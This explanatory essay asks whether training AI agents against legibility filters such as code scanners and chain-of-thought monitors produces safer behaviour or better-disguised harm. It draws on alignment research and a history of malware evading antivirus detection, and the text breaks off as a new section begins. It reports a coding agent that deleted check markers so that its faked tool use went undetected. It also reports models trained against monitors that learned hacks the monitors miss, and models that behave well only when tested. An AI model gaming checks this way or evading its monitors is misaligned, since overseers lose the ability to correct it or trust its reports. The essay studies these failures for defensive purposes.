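# Training AI agents against legibility filters: safer behaviour or better-disguised harm?

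## What a legibility filter is and what training against one could produce

A legibility filter is a check that accepts or rejects an AI agent based on what can be read in its code, stated reasoning or answers. An agent here is a language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) with tools that let it carry out tasks by itself. For example, a developer might run a security scanner over every program her coding agent writes. If the scanner raises no alert, she keeps the agent. If it raises one, she changes the agent and tries again. After enough rounds the alerts stop, but the scan results can't show whether the agent has stopped writing dangerous code or now writes dangerous code that the scanner does not recognise.

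Something close to this has happened in a system described in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Coding agents rewrite their own software, but not the language model they run on, and new agents are most likely to be built from those that score well. One experiment targeted a fault in which the model, given very long inputs, sometimes made up its tool use. It wrote out a command and a result, even a list of passed tests, without running anything. To detect this, the researchers had the software add special markers to the log at each real tool use, then searched the model's own prose for those markers. A marker in the prose meant that the model was imitating a tool call.

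The score, averaged over three programming tasks, ranged from 0 to 2. Within 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 by partly fixing the fault. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. Its new code no longer logged the markers, although the instructions said to leave them alone, so the search found nothing even though the fault remained. The agents could not read the checking code during this run. Zhang and colleagues found that such cases became more frequent when agents could read it.

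### Reading an agent's work and watching it

The developer's scanner is a syntactic monitor, a legibility filter that matches patterns in text or code without running it or testing its effects. Programmers call such tools static analysers. A typical rule flags a risky command wherever it occurs. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) point out in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* that the rule matches whether or not the task requires the command, and that rules of this kind miss most logic errors, omitted permission checks and anything that depends on run-time behaviour.

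A legibility filter can also be a second language model that reads the agent's work and rates how suspicious it looks. Unlike a pattern-based filter, it can follow an argument or notice an odd design, but it still bases its rating only on reading the work.

It may also read the agent's reasoning. Many current models write a chain of thought, working through the problem in ordinary language before they answer or act. Developers value it because a harmful plan that takes a lot of reasoning is likely to show up there. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from what the model shows, which is different from readability. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score two components of it, each from 0 to 4. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text, even if the reasoning is confused, mistaken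 or uninformative about the final answer. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. The five models they tested all averaged above 95 per cent on both measures, on hard problems that the models had solved. The models were tested under ordinary conditions, and Emmons and colleagues warn that these scores cannot replace tests against a model that is trying to evade monitoring.

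A behavioural monitor, by contrast, checks what a program or agent does when it runs, such as which files it opens, which machines it contacts and where it sends money. Two programs can look very different and do the same thing. *Vibe Coded Malware 4*, a paper from University College Cork, makes this point about malicious code generated by AI tools, where the text can differ in each copy while the behaviour stays comparatively stable. A behavioural monitor is therefore usually harder to fool than a filter that reads the text, though it covers only the run it observes. Evaluation awareness, a language model's recognition that it is being tested, is a further complication, because a model that can tell a test from real use can behave well only during the test.

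### Blocking, selecting and training

A filter's effect on an agent depends on how the developer uses its verdict. The mildest use is to block a single output. If the filter flags a program, the developer does not ship it, and the agent does not change. The filter's usefulness then depends on its true positive rate (the share of bad cases it catches) and its false positive rate (the share of good cases it wrongly flags). Neither rate means much alone, since a filter that flags everything catches every bad case.

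*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) uses an example to show how the two rates combine. Suppose that of every 100 models a laboratory trains, 10 are aligned, meaning that they pursue what their developers intend, and 90 are not. A test flags 90 per cent of the misaligned models and 10 per cent of the aligned ones, so 9 misaligned and 9 aligned models pass. Only half of the models that pass are aligned, because so few were aligned to begin with.

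Suppose the laboratory uses the test to select among finished models. It trains a model, tests it and, if it fails, discards it and starts again with a different training recipe. The model it keeps is a random draw from those that pass, so the chance that it is aligned rises from 10 to 50 per cent. The laboratory needs five or six complete training runs, on average, for each model that passes.

The third use is to train on the test's verdict, penalising the model during training when it fails. MacDermott assumes that for any misaligned model that fails the test, a nearly identical misaligned model passes. A small change to the model is then enough to earn a pass, so the chance of an aligned model probably stays near 10 per cent. He says "probably" because the result depends on the path that training takes, which the arithmetic does not settle. Selection may not help much either. If only 1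 per cent of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, selection raises the chance to about 2 per cent. A commenter on the post added that training recipes may well succeed or fail together, in which case trying another one helps less than the example implies.

The usual way to train on a verdict is reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The procedure doesn't take into account why an attempt scored well, so it can reinforce reward hacking, which is scoring well on a task's reward without doing what the task was meant to achieve. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses the term for several mechanisms, including exploiting the visible tests, tampering with the environment that runs them, and neglecting unmeasured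 aspects of quality.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems with a loophole in the grading, and penalised it whenever a monitor flagged it for exploiting the loophole. Training ran for 400 steps, and at each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 16 problems. One monitor was a language model that judged the output, and the other was a probe, a small classifier of the model's internal activity. The researchers set both to a false positive rate of 5 per cent on their calibration data. Most runs still ended in reward hacking, and the models had learned to produce hacks that the monitors missed.

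A second test in the same study helps to explain why. The researchers made artificial monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels, so that the monitors were right only 70 or 90 per cent of the time. These did at least as well as the real monitors, even where the real ones had been more accurate before training. A model can learn the pattern in a real monitor's mistakes because the monitor keeps getting the same sort of case wrong, but random mistakes have no pattern to learn. A filter's true positive rate describes how it performs on the outputs used to measure it, and training changes the outputs.

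In practice, developers can move from one use to another without deciding to. The 50 per cent in MacDermott's example depends on discarding the failures and starting afresh. The Darwin Gödel Machine also selected whole agents, but it repeatedly modified the ones it had, and that was enough to produce a perfect score without fixing the fault. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower version, in which developers use a monitor to find and patch flaws in their training tasks, and the repeated patching may itself put evolutionary pressure on chains of thought from one training run to the next. Sometimes it happens by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* recounts how errors at Anthropic exposed the reasoning of several Claude models to the training signal.

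### Three results with the same pass rate

Suppose the coding agent is building a web page where customers look up their orders, and its first version has a security flaw that lets a stranger read everyone's orders. The scanner flags the line responsible, and training or selection continues until the alert is gone. The best result is benign behaviour, where the agent now writes pages without the flaw. A worse result is evasive transparency, where harmful behaviour continues but its visible trace looks open and harmless. For example, the flaw remains, but the code is tidy and comes with a reassuring explanation. The term describes the result and doesn't imply that the agent wants to deceive. A third result is empty compliance, where the output passes because the flagged part is gone or the work no longer functions. The agent might remove the order search altogether, or produce a page that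 doesn't load. Such a page doesn't expose customers' data, but they can't use it to look up their orders.

The filter's pass rate cannot distinguish between these outcomes. If all hundred models in the earlier example pass after training on the test, up from 18, the 90 bad models may have become good, they may have stopped doing much of anything, or they may have stayed bad in ways the test misses. In the last case, the test's true positive rate has fallen from 90 per cent to zero, even though the test itself hasn't changed.

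To tell the cases apart, we need a measure of the true outcome that played no part in the training or selection. For the order page, someone has to try both to break in and to look up an order. Lunghi and colleagues ran an equivalent check on code that models wrote with a scanner's alerts as guidance. They labelled an alert "Solved" if the final program worked and was secure, "Silenced" if the alert had gone but the working program was still insecure, and "Broke" if a working program had stopped working. A silenced alert doesn't necessarily mean a hidden flaw, since the program may have had some other weakness all along. On one set of tasks, the scanner's guidance significantly raised the share of working programs without alerts in 12 of 12 comparisons, but a separate judgement of security showed a significant gain in only 2.

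The essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) explains that once a developer has trained on a measure, the remaining misbehaviour is mostly the kind that the measure misses, so running it again at the end reveals little. A different check helps to the extent that it catches what the first one misses, so a second scanner with many of the same rules is a poor choice. A check that watches the program run can also miss misbehaviour if training rewarded the agent based on such runs. In the Qwen3-4B experiment, for example, the grading loophole was in tests that executed the code.

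This is a case of Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." MacDermott puts it in terms of probability. Let A stand for "the model is aligned" and B for "the model passes the test". A developer sees that P(A|B), the chance of A given B, is high, so she optimises for B. But the chance that the resulting model is aligned is often only P(A), the chance she started with. In the example of the hundred models, that is 10 per cent instead of the 50 per cent she had hoped for.

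Training on a measure can still have some of its intended effect under the law. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about AI safety, wrote in 2022 that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts works partly towards more aligned thoughts and partly towards unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. Even on his account, some of the training pressure favours alignment, and the dispute is over how much.

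### Why malware is the usual comparison

Malware, software written to do harm, has faced both kinds of monitor for decades. Malware writers first changed how their programs looked to get past detectors that read files. Later, when defenders began running suspect programs in sealed-off environments called sandboxes, some malware began to check for the sandbox and act harmless inside it. In *Evasive Intelligence*, Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluations of AI agents can fail in the same way, because an agent with tools can also pick up clues about whether it is being tested.

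The main difference between malware and AI agents is that malware is harmful by design, while developers generally build agents for useful work. Malware authors also deliberately rewrite programs that get caught, whereas reinforcement learning can produce disguised outputs without anyone intending it, wherever those outputs happen to score better than improved ones.

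## What theory predicts: when a scoring rule rewards improvement and when it rewards disguise

Economists and educators have long asked whether people respond to a test by improving or by gaming it. A teacher who sets an exam wants her students to learn the material, but she can only mark what they hand in, which they can improve by studying or by cheating. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2019) shows exactly when a marking scheme can make studying a student's best choice. This depends on how much studying and cheating each raise the marks, and on whether the same cheating works on more than one piece of work.

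### The price of cheating

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, an agent has a fixed budget of effort to divide among several actions, and xⱼ is the effort that goes into action j. The evaluator can't observe the effort. She observes only features, such as a test mark and a homework mark, and each feature depends on effort like this:

Fᵢ = fᵢ(α₁ᵢx₁ + α₂ᵢx₂ + … + αₘᵢxₘ)

The number αⱼᵢ is what one unit of effort on action j contributes to feature i, and it is never negative. The function fᵢ converts the total of these contributions into the feature's value. It always rises with the total, but may rise more and more slowly, since a tenth hour of revision usually adds less than the first. The evaluator combines the features into a single score, and the agent divides its effort to maximise that score. The scoring rule has to be monotone, meaning that higher features never lower the score and there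 is always some feature whose increase would raise it.

A student has only a test to prepare for. Each hour of studying adds 2 points to his score, and each hour of cheating adds 3, so in six hours he can gain 12 points by studying or 18 by cheating. The teacher can't fix this by rewarding high scores more steeply, because the student can always score higher by spending the same time cheating.

Kleinberg and Raghavan measure this with a quantity they call substitutability, written κⱼ (kappa). It is the smallest amount of effort, spread over any mix of actions, that does at least as much for every feature as one unit of effort on action j:

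κⱼ = the minimum of y₁ + … + yₘ, where α₁ᵢy₁ + … + αₘᵢyₘ ≥ αⱼᵢ for every feature i, and no yₖ is negative

κⱼ can't exceed 1, because an action can always substitute for itself. For studying, with one test, it is 2/3. Whenever κⱼ is below 1, the agent can replace all its effort on action j, keep every feature at least as high and have some effort left over. Under a monotone rule, the agent can always use leftover effort to raise its score, so the original plan wasn't optimal. No monotone rule can therefore induce the agent to put any effort into action j.

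Now suppose the teacher also sets homework. Studying contributes 2 to each mark. Cheating on the test still contributes 3, but only to the test, and copying homework answers from the internet contributes 3, but only to the homework. Because studying raises both marks, replacing an hour of it takes 2/3 of an hour of cheating and 2/3 of an hour of copying, or 4/3 hours in all. That is longer than the hour of studying, so κ for studying is 1, even though cheating is still the quickest way to raise the test mark alone and copying is the quickest way to raise the homework mark alone.

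When κⱼ is 1, a linear rule, which scores a weighted sum of the features, can make it optimal to put the whole budget into action j. The proof uses a standard result about linear programmes. The search for the substitute that takes the least effort is paired with a search for weights, and both problems have the same optimal value. If no substitute takes less effort than action j, suitable weights must therefore exist. A linear rule can induce anything that a more elaborate monotone rule can.

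The teacher can still get the weights wrong. Suppose marks rise in proportion to effort and the test makes up a share w of the grade. An hour of studying then adds 2 to the grade, an hour of cheating adds 3w, and an hour of copying adds 3(1 − w). Studying adds the most only if w is between one third and two thirds. If the test counts for 80 per cent of the grade, an hour of cheating adds 2.4, so the student cheats.

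The homework protects the teacher only as long as cheating on it takes separate work. Suppose the student finds a single trick that raises both marks, such as getting hold of the teacher's answer file, and an hour spent on it raises each mark by 3. Then 2/3 of an hour of it replaces an hour of studying, κ falls back to 2/3, and no choice of weights will help. Even a trick that raised each mark by only 2.1 an hour would beat studying.

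### From students to coding agents

For a coding agent, the actions are the ways its output can change, such as adding the missing permission check to the order page or rewording the line that the scanner flags. The features are the scanner's verdict and whatever else the developer scores. Effort has no exact counterpart, but a reasonable approximation is the amount of search or training needed before the change appears and persists. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the check for markers was the only feature related to the fault, and hiding the fault by removing the markers took only two modifications.

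The classroom arithmetic extends to any number of filters. Suppose a unit of effort spent on fixing the code raises the score on each of n filters by s, while a unit spent on disguise raises the score on only one filter by d, because each filter needs its own disguise. Then κ for fixing is the smaller of n × s/d and 1. If disguise raises a filter's score ten times as much as fixing does, the developer needs ten filters with no disguise in common to bring κ to 1.

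The developer does much better with a check that disguise can't improve. Suppose a tester tries to read strangers' orders, and closing the hole is the only way to stop the tester. Any substitute for fixing the code then has to include fixing the code, so this one feature is enough to bring κ to 1, provided that the developer gives it enough weight against the scanner. But once the check is part of the score, it is no longer independent, and the developer needs another one to find out whether the training worked.

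Keeping the rule secret is a weaker defence. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that information about an evaluation tends to leak through the decisions it produces. Each reward is such a decision, and an agent receives thousands of them. The agent that removed its markers did so without access to the checking code.

The model makes several assumptions that fit students better than language models. It assumes that the evaluator knows every α, but a developer rarely knows how much easier it is to hide a flaw than to fix it. It also assumes that the agent finds the best possible use of its effort. Reinforcement learning only strengthens outputs that the language model happens to produce, so the language model may never find an easy disguise, or it may find one early and keep using it even though fixing the code would have scored higher. Experiments have to determine which happens, and researchers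 who trained models against a lie detector got honest models under some settings and evasive ones under others.

Another assumption is that no action lowers any feature. This leaves out an agent that satisfies the scanner by breaking the page, so the model understates how much an ordinary test of whether the page works would reduce empty compliance. The restriction to monotone rules also excludes a developer who looks harder when a result is suspiciously clean.

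### Gaming and improvement as causes and effects

Kleinberg and Raghavan let the evaluator decide which actions count as improvement. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) give a definition in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*. Their running example is a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, applicants who contribute more because of the screening will improve. But skilled engineers may simply contribute more, in which case an applicant who pads her record learns nothing. Past data may show the same correlation between contributions and skill in both cases.

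Let Y be the quality that the evaluator cares about and f her rule. Miller and colleagues define the improvement that f produces, I(f), as the average of Y after people have responded to the rule minus the average before. The rule incentivises improvement if I(f) is above zero and gaming otherwise. Because I(f) is based on averages, a rule can count as incentivising improvement even if some people cheat. The definition also stretches the word "gaming" to cover a rule that nobody responds to.

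Readable code raises the same problem. Programmers who take care over permissions may also tend to write clear comments, and if so, clear comments will predict secure code quite well. Training a model to write clear comments would then make its comments clearer but might not change how it handles permissions. This suggests filtering only on things that cause security and ignoring things that merely correlate with it.

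Miller and colleagues show that the recipe fails because the cost of changing the features also matters. In their example, a feature X causes quality Y, which in turn causes another feature, Z. The rule scores only Z, which has no effect on quality. Changing X by a and Z by b costs ½(C₁₁a² + 2C₁₂ab + C₂₂b²), scaled so that C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂² = 1. The best response raises Z by C₁₁ and changes both X and Y by −C₁₂.

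Suppose C₁₁ and C₂₂ are both 1.25 and C₁₂ is −0.75. Raising Z by 1 alone costs 0.625, but also raising X by 0.6 reduces the total cost to 0.4. Because C₁₂ is negative, each change makes the other easier, as when an engineer who has learned more finds it easier to contribute. In this case people raise X by 0.75 and quality rises by 0.75, although the rule scores only a symptom. If C₁₂ is zero, they change only Z and quality stays the same. If C₁₂ is +0.75, they let X fall, and quality drops by 0.75 while their scores rise.

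A legibility filter that checks only how code looks can still make agents safer if the easiest way to pass it is to write safe code. That is plausible for some flaws, such as an outdated encryption function, where the easiest way to satisfy a scanner may be to call the modern one. But when the flaw is a missing permission check, where the program has to decide who may see what, writing code that looks safe is probably much easier than writing a check that works.

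Miller and colleagues also prove that anyone who can reliably design rules that produce improvement could use the same ability to work out which variables cause which. Designing such rules is therefore at least as hard as discovering causes, which is hard in general. They point out that Kleinberg and Raghavan assume an evaluator who already knows which kinds of effort lead to improvement, which is itself causal knowledge. A developer can't get that knowledge from a filter's true positive rate, which is only a correlation.

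### What spreads after the filter

Effort is an awkward concept to apply to a system that doesn't plan. One can also treat training as selection and ask which agents or behaviours become more common.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 agents, of which 900 are benign, 90 are harmful in a way that a filter detects, and 10 are harmful in a way that it misses. Discarding every agent the filter flags leaves 910, 10 of them harmful, so the harmful share drops from 10 per cent to 1.1 per cent. This is a real gain, but running the filter again will remove nothing.

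Suppose next that the developer copies the agents over many rounds according to how well they do their tasks, and that the harmful ones multiply 1.2 times as fast as the others, perhaps because they save time by skipping the permission checks. The ratio of harmful to benign agents starts at 10 to 900 and grows by a factor of 1.2 each round. The harmful share is back above 10 per cent after 13 rounds, passes one half after about 25, and reaches 99 per cent after 50. Without the filter, it would have reached one half in a little over 12 rounds, so the filter delayed that point by about 12 or 13 rounds.

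The result depends entirely on the harmful agents' 1.2 advantage. Without it, their share would stay at 1.1 per cent, and if harm slowed them down, their share would shrink. A second check that used different evidence would need to remove only a sixth of the hidden harmful agents in each round to cancel the advantage exactly, since 1.2 × 5/6 = 1.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give the general rule behind such examples. They show that reinforcement learning obeys the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Let s be the amount of some trait in an output, and let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies that output's probability. The change in the average level of the trait, T, is then

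ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

The first term is the covariance between the two, which is positive if outputs with more of the trait gain probability. The second term is zero for a trait that anyone can read off the output. It matters only when the step can change an output's score, as may happen with traits measured inside the model.

In the example of the thousand agents, the filter multiplies the share of each flagged agent by 0 and the share of every other agent by about 1.1. The covariance between this multiplier and being harmful is about −8.9 percentage points, which is the fall in the harmful share from 10 to 1.1 per cent. The covariance with being both harmful and undetectable is +0.1 points. The filter does not reward that trait, which becomes more common because the flagged agents are removed.

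Soubki and colleagues call a trait that changes in this way, without being a target of the reward, a hitchhiker. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, they made a trait correlate with answer quality but didn't reward the trait itself. The trait rose when the correlation was positive and fell when it was negative. If no answer had the trait at the start, it couldn't spread. They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic where the prompt included someone else's suggested answer. The suggestion was right between 10 and 90 per cent of the time, depending on the run, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The Price equation closely tracked the change in how much wrong suggestions swayed the model.

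This equation holds for any training step, but it needs the probabilities from after the step as well as before. To forecast what training will do, a developer needs a way to estimate ω in advance. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt to do this. Before reinforcement learning, developers usually train a model to imitate example answers, a stage known as supervised fine-tuning. The Beam developers found that the behaviours present after that stage helped predict those of the final model, but that some became far more or less common during reinforcement learning. They predicted the changes more accurately by combining each behaviour's starting prevalence with its selective advantage, meaning how much better its rewards are than those of the alternatives.

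Under their training method, each batch pushes a behaviour in proportion to π × Ā, where π is the fraction of attempts that contain the behaviour and Ā is how far those attempts score above average. With equal Ā, a behaviour found in 1 per cent of attempts gets a tenth of the push of one found in 10 per cent. Among the thousand agents, by contrast, the harmful ones multiply at the same rate however rare they are. A rare disguise should therefore spread more slowly at first in this kind of training than the 25 rounds suggest, and cutting its starting share should delay it by more than it would among the thousand agents.

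However, cutting the starting share may be harder than it looks. Discarding a harmful agent removes all of its behaviour, but a model can still learn a harmful trait after examples of it are discarded from the training data. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, report that such filtering often works surprisingly poorly. They studied traits that a version of Google's Gemini learned during supervised fine-tuning, including confusion about dates and a tendency to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Both came largely from the "teacher" model that wrote the example answers. For certain small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the trait, but dropping those prompts from the data did not. They don't yet know which features of the remaining data carry the trait.

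Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) examines where an advantage like the 1.2 comes from in real training. Teun van der Weij and colleagues published it on 3 December with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they verified it on different training pipelines and models. If the developer in the example knew that harmful agents were spreading because they finished sooner, she could change how she rewards speed, which would do more than adding another filter.

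Theory also gives a reason to be cautious about the advice to use many different checks. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to compare two ways an AI can score well in training. It can learn behaviours that happen to earn reward in each task, or it can reason about what will earn reward and do that. More varied training favours the second way, because it carries over from task to task. Even if such reasoning is very rare at the start, enough variety makes it dominant by the end. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's terms, working out what the grader rewards is like the answer file, a single trick that raises every mark. Adding filters makes it harder to learn a separate disguise for each one, but it may also favour a model that has a general method for producing disguises. So far this is a hypothesis from a toy model, and it doesn't apply to checks that only real improvement can pass.

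### Why no detector is perfect, and why that matters less than it seems

People often cite a much older result to argue that filters are bound to fail. In the 1980s Fred Cohen, an early academic researcher of computer viruses, proved that no program can detect every virus without error. He defined a virus as a program that can alter other programs to include a possibly changed copy of itself.

Suppose there is a perfect detector that correctly labels any program "virus" or "not a virus". Imagine a program that contains a copy of this detector and runs it on its own text. If the label is "virus", the program stops without doing anything. If the label is "not a virus", the program spreads. Either way the detector is wrong about this program, so there can be no perfect detector.

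Cohen's result is closely related to a theorem that the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for all programs, any property of what a program computes (as opposed to how its text looks) that some programs have and others don't. To see why this holds for harm, suppose we have any program P. We can build another program that runs P, sealed off so that it can't affect anything, and then deletes a customer's files if P finishes. The new program is harmful exactly when P finishes. A perfect detector of harm could therefore tell whether any given program will finish, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

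Both theorems apply to any method of analysis, so they give no reason to prefer behavioural monitors to syntactic ones. They establish that every detector gets at least one program wrong, but not how many it gets wrong or whether anyone will ever write those programs. A detector could still be useful, for example by being right about 99.9 per cent of the programs people actually run.

The theorems also rule out only detectors that produce neither false alarms nor misses. A developer who can tolerate false alarms can avoid misses altogether, for example by accepting only programs written in a restricted language that has no command for altering other programs. Many harmless programs would fail this test, but no virus would pass. The theorems apply to detectors that must judge any program, but a developer can often choose which programs to allow.

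Questions with a time limit are also decidable. Whether a program will ever delete a file is undecidable in general, but you can find out whether it deletes one in the first ten minutes on a given machine and input by running it. A sandbox does this, though its result doesn't cover the eleventh minute. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to questions about the text itself, so a scanner can be exactly right about whether a risky command appears in a file. Its result misleads only when someone treats it as an answer about what the program will do.

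The effect of training against a filter therefore depends less on the impossibility proofs than on how hard it is to disguise harmful code compared with fixing it. The proofs show that any filter that accepts all harmless programs will also accept some harmful one, but not that training will find that program, or that finding it will be easier than writing safe code. The programs in the proofs are also unusual, since Cohen's has to contain a copy of the detector meant to catch it. Antivirus companies still caught a great many viruses after he published, and their main difficulty was that virus writers kept finding easy ways to change how their programs looked.

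## How malware changed in response to static detectors

The first viruses for personal computers were easy to detect because every copy of a virus was identical. Nachenberg (1997), an engineer at the antivirus company Symantec, describes the early detection method in *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution*. Researchers took each new virus apart and picked out a signature, a sequence of bytes found in every copy of that virus and nowhere else. A scanner then searched a computer's files for known signatures. A signature was typically 16 to 30 bytes long, while a complete virus had several thousand bytes (Kephart, Sorkin and colleagues, *Fighting Computer Viruses*). A virus writer could therefore defeat the scanner by changing only that small part of the virus.

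Scanners spread quickly. Solomon's *A Brief History of PC Viruses* dates the first antivirus companies to 1988, and his firm wrote one of the earliest toolkits at the end of that year. IBM sent its scanner to customers in September 1989.

### Viruses that varied their appearance

In an encrypted virus, most of the code is scrambled, and a short routine at the start unscrambles it when the program runs. If each copy uses a different key, the scrambled part differs in every file but does the same thing when it runs. Nachenberg presents encryption as the virus writers' response to scanners, but a German programmer wrote Cascade, one of the first encrypted viruses, in 1987, before there was much of an antivirus industry. Solomon says the reason for the encryption "was not clear". It may have been an experiment that turned out to be useful once scanners arrived.

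The unscrambling routine still had to be readable, and at first it was the same in every copy, so scanners searched for it instead. It usually had only 10 to 15 distinctive bytes, and shorter signatures are more likely to turn up in harmless programs. Symantec's scanner therefore tried to unscramble the rest of the suspected virus as a second check.

In 1990 Mark Washburn wrote 1260, the first polymorphic virus, meaning that the unscrambling routine itself varied from copy to copy. The longest sequence that all copies shared was two bytes, far too short for a signature. To detect the virus, a vendor had to write a small program that applied logical tests to each file. According to Solomon, many vendors couldn't do this because they had been getting their signatures from a newsletter, from IBM's scanner or from a competitor's product. Those who could write the tests got more false alarms,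 since a test loose enough to cover every form of the virus also matched some innocent files.

Washburn's viruses weren't infectious enough to spread far. Tequila, which appeared in April 1991, was the first polymorphic virus to become widespread. A few scanners could detect it by May, but not all the major ones could do so reliably until September.

Scanners had to be reliable because small misses added up. If a scanner misses 1 per cent of the infected files, the virus spreads again from those files, the user cleans up again, and the scanner misses another 1 per cent. In the 2001 Symantec paper *Hunting For Metamorphic*, Ször and Ferrie recall tests in which most scanners missed some files infected by one family of polymorphic viruses, occasionally as many as 10 per cent. If each outbreak infects every clean file and the scanner misses a tenth of the newly infected files, then after seven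 rounds of cleaning more than half the files carry a virus that the scanner can't detect. The user sees fewer infections each time and, as Solomon points out, concludes that the virus has gone.

The family in those tests used the Mutation Engine, which a Bulgarian author known as Dark Avenger released in January 1992. It was a ready-made component that could turn a simple virus into a polymorphic one. Researchers expected a flood of new viruses, but only a dozen or two ever used the engine. Virus writers soon realised that a scanner able to detect one of these viruses could detect all of them fairly easily, because they shared the same component.

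Defenders found a more general solution in the mid-1990s. The unscrambling routine varied from copy to copy, but the code underneath was always the same, and the virus had to unscramble it in order to run. Scanners therefore began to run each suspect program inside an emulator, a simulated computer where it could do no damage, and to search the emulator's memory for ordinary signatures as the code appeared. Nachenberg calls this technique generic decryption. It still detects a virus by the text of its code, and runs the program only to get a readable copy of that text.

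Emulation shifted the balance of effort considerably towards defenders. Nachenberg (1996), in *Understanding and Managing Polymorphic Viruses*, wrote that antivirus companies often spent days or months on the detection routine for a single polymorphic virus. A year later he reported that researchers using the new technique needed only minutes or hours, while virus writers often spent weeks or months on an elaborate engine. Both papers come from a company that was selling the technique, but Ször and Ferrie later gave similar figures. Nachenberg also acknowledged the technique's limits. An emulator has to stop at some point, and running each program for five minutes would catch almost every polymorphic virus but make the scanner too slow to use, while stopping after a few instructions would miss some. He also warned that some kinds of polymorphic virus could escape the technique and might be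 no harder to write.

### Viruses that rewrote themselves

A metamorphic virus rewrites its whole body in each generation, changing the instructions but not their effect, so there is no constant code to unscramble. A few existed for DOS, the operating system that most personal computers ran before Windows. According to Ször and Ferrie, the move to Windows set virus writers back by years because they first had to learn how to infect the new system.

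The early Windows examples were easier to detect than they sounded. Regswap, from December 1998, kept the same instructions and changed only which of the processor's storage slots they used, so a search pattern with some positions left blank could still find it. Ghost, from May 2000, shuffled its ten subroutines, which gives 3,628,800 possible orders, but search strings could find it too. Having many possible forms doesn't make a virus hard to detect if some part is the same in all of them.

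Later viruses left scanners much less to search for. Evol, from July 2000, changed even the fixed numbers in its code. The Zperm family appeared the same year, and no search string could find it in a file or in memory. Zmist, from early 2001, took apart the program it was infecting and scattered itself through that program's code. Ször and Ferrie called it one of the most complex viruses ever written.

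Defenders responded by looking for features that were harder for the virus to change. Some metamorphic viruses added meaningless filler but carried out their essential instructions in the same order, so a scanner could skip the filler and check the order. Others had to ask the operating system for the same services each time, and an emulator could watch for those requests, which was closer to behavioural monitoring. In *Defeating polymorphism through code optimization*, Perriot wrote that experts widely regarded emulation as the most powerful defence against polymorphic viruses, but that it used a lot of computing time and reached its limits with metamorphic ones. Ször and Ferrie report that most antivirus products still missed the DOS virus ACG from time to time, even though it appeared regularly in a trade journal's tests. Some vendors took shortcuts, such as judging a file by its overall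 structure, but these often produced too many false alarms.

### Packed files

Malware writers could also hide code from scanners with existing tools called packers. A packer compresses or encrypts a finished program and adds a routine that restores it in memory when it runs. This changes the bytes in the file but not what the program does. Software companies first used packers to save disk space, and later to stop competitors from reverse-engineering their programs. *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (2021) reports that malware authors adopted them because they also block static analysis.

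Antivirus companies could unpack a file in an emulator, which was slow, or write a dedicated unpacker for each common packer, which a slightly modified packer could defeat. Some treated the packer itself as evidence of malware. Szappanos (2007), in *Exepacker blacklisting*, explains why his company, VirusBuster, began doing this in December 2006. Some packers were common in malware but rare in legitimate software, so the scanner flagged any file that used one. In the first quarter of 2007 this caught 20,000 incoming samples, most of which the company would otherwise have missed, and drew fewer than a dozen complaints about false alarms. Twenty database entries covered about 60,000 samples in the company's collection, whereas ordinary signatures needed 140,000 entries for 240,000.

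Szappanos concedes that this method detects only the packer, not the malicious code. The packer isn't what makes a program harmful, so a malware author could get off the blacklist by changing packers. He says that authors switched to a more complicated packer whenever antivirus software could unpack the old one. The developers of Bagle, a family of malware that fetched updates from the internet, started with a public packer and modified its source code until it was effectively their own. In March 2006 they moved to ASProtect, a commercial product that legitimate companies also used to protect their software. ASProtect hid malware well because VirusBuster couldn't blacklist it without flagging those companies' programs, and Szappanos had yet to see an antivirus engine that could unpack it.

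Bagle's creators also repacked the file on their server about every five minutes. The antivirus company Eset counted 38,261 variants of another malware family, Swizzor, in one week of September 2005. Writing a signature for each variant was pointless, because users would be downloading a newer one before the update reached them.

Defenders then learned to recognise packing in general. *Similarity-based matching meets Malware Diversity* (2014) lists signs of packing, such as data that looks unusually random, and reports a growing shift to customised and less common packers. In *SoK*, Ugarte-Pedrero, Balzarotti and colleagues found that nearly all antivirus products by then tried to unpack files before applying signatures. Many unpacking tools assumed that the whole program would be readable in memory at some point. The more complex packers prevented this by restoring only the piece of code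 about to run, and some hid it again afterwards.

### Running the program instead of reading it

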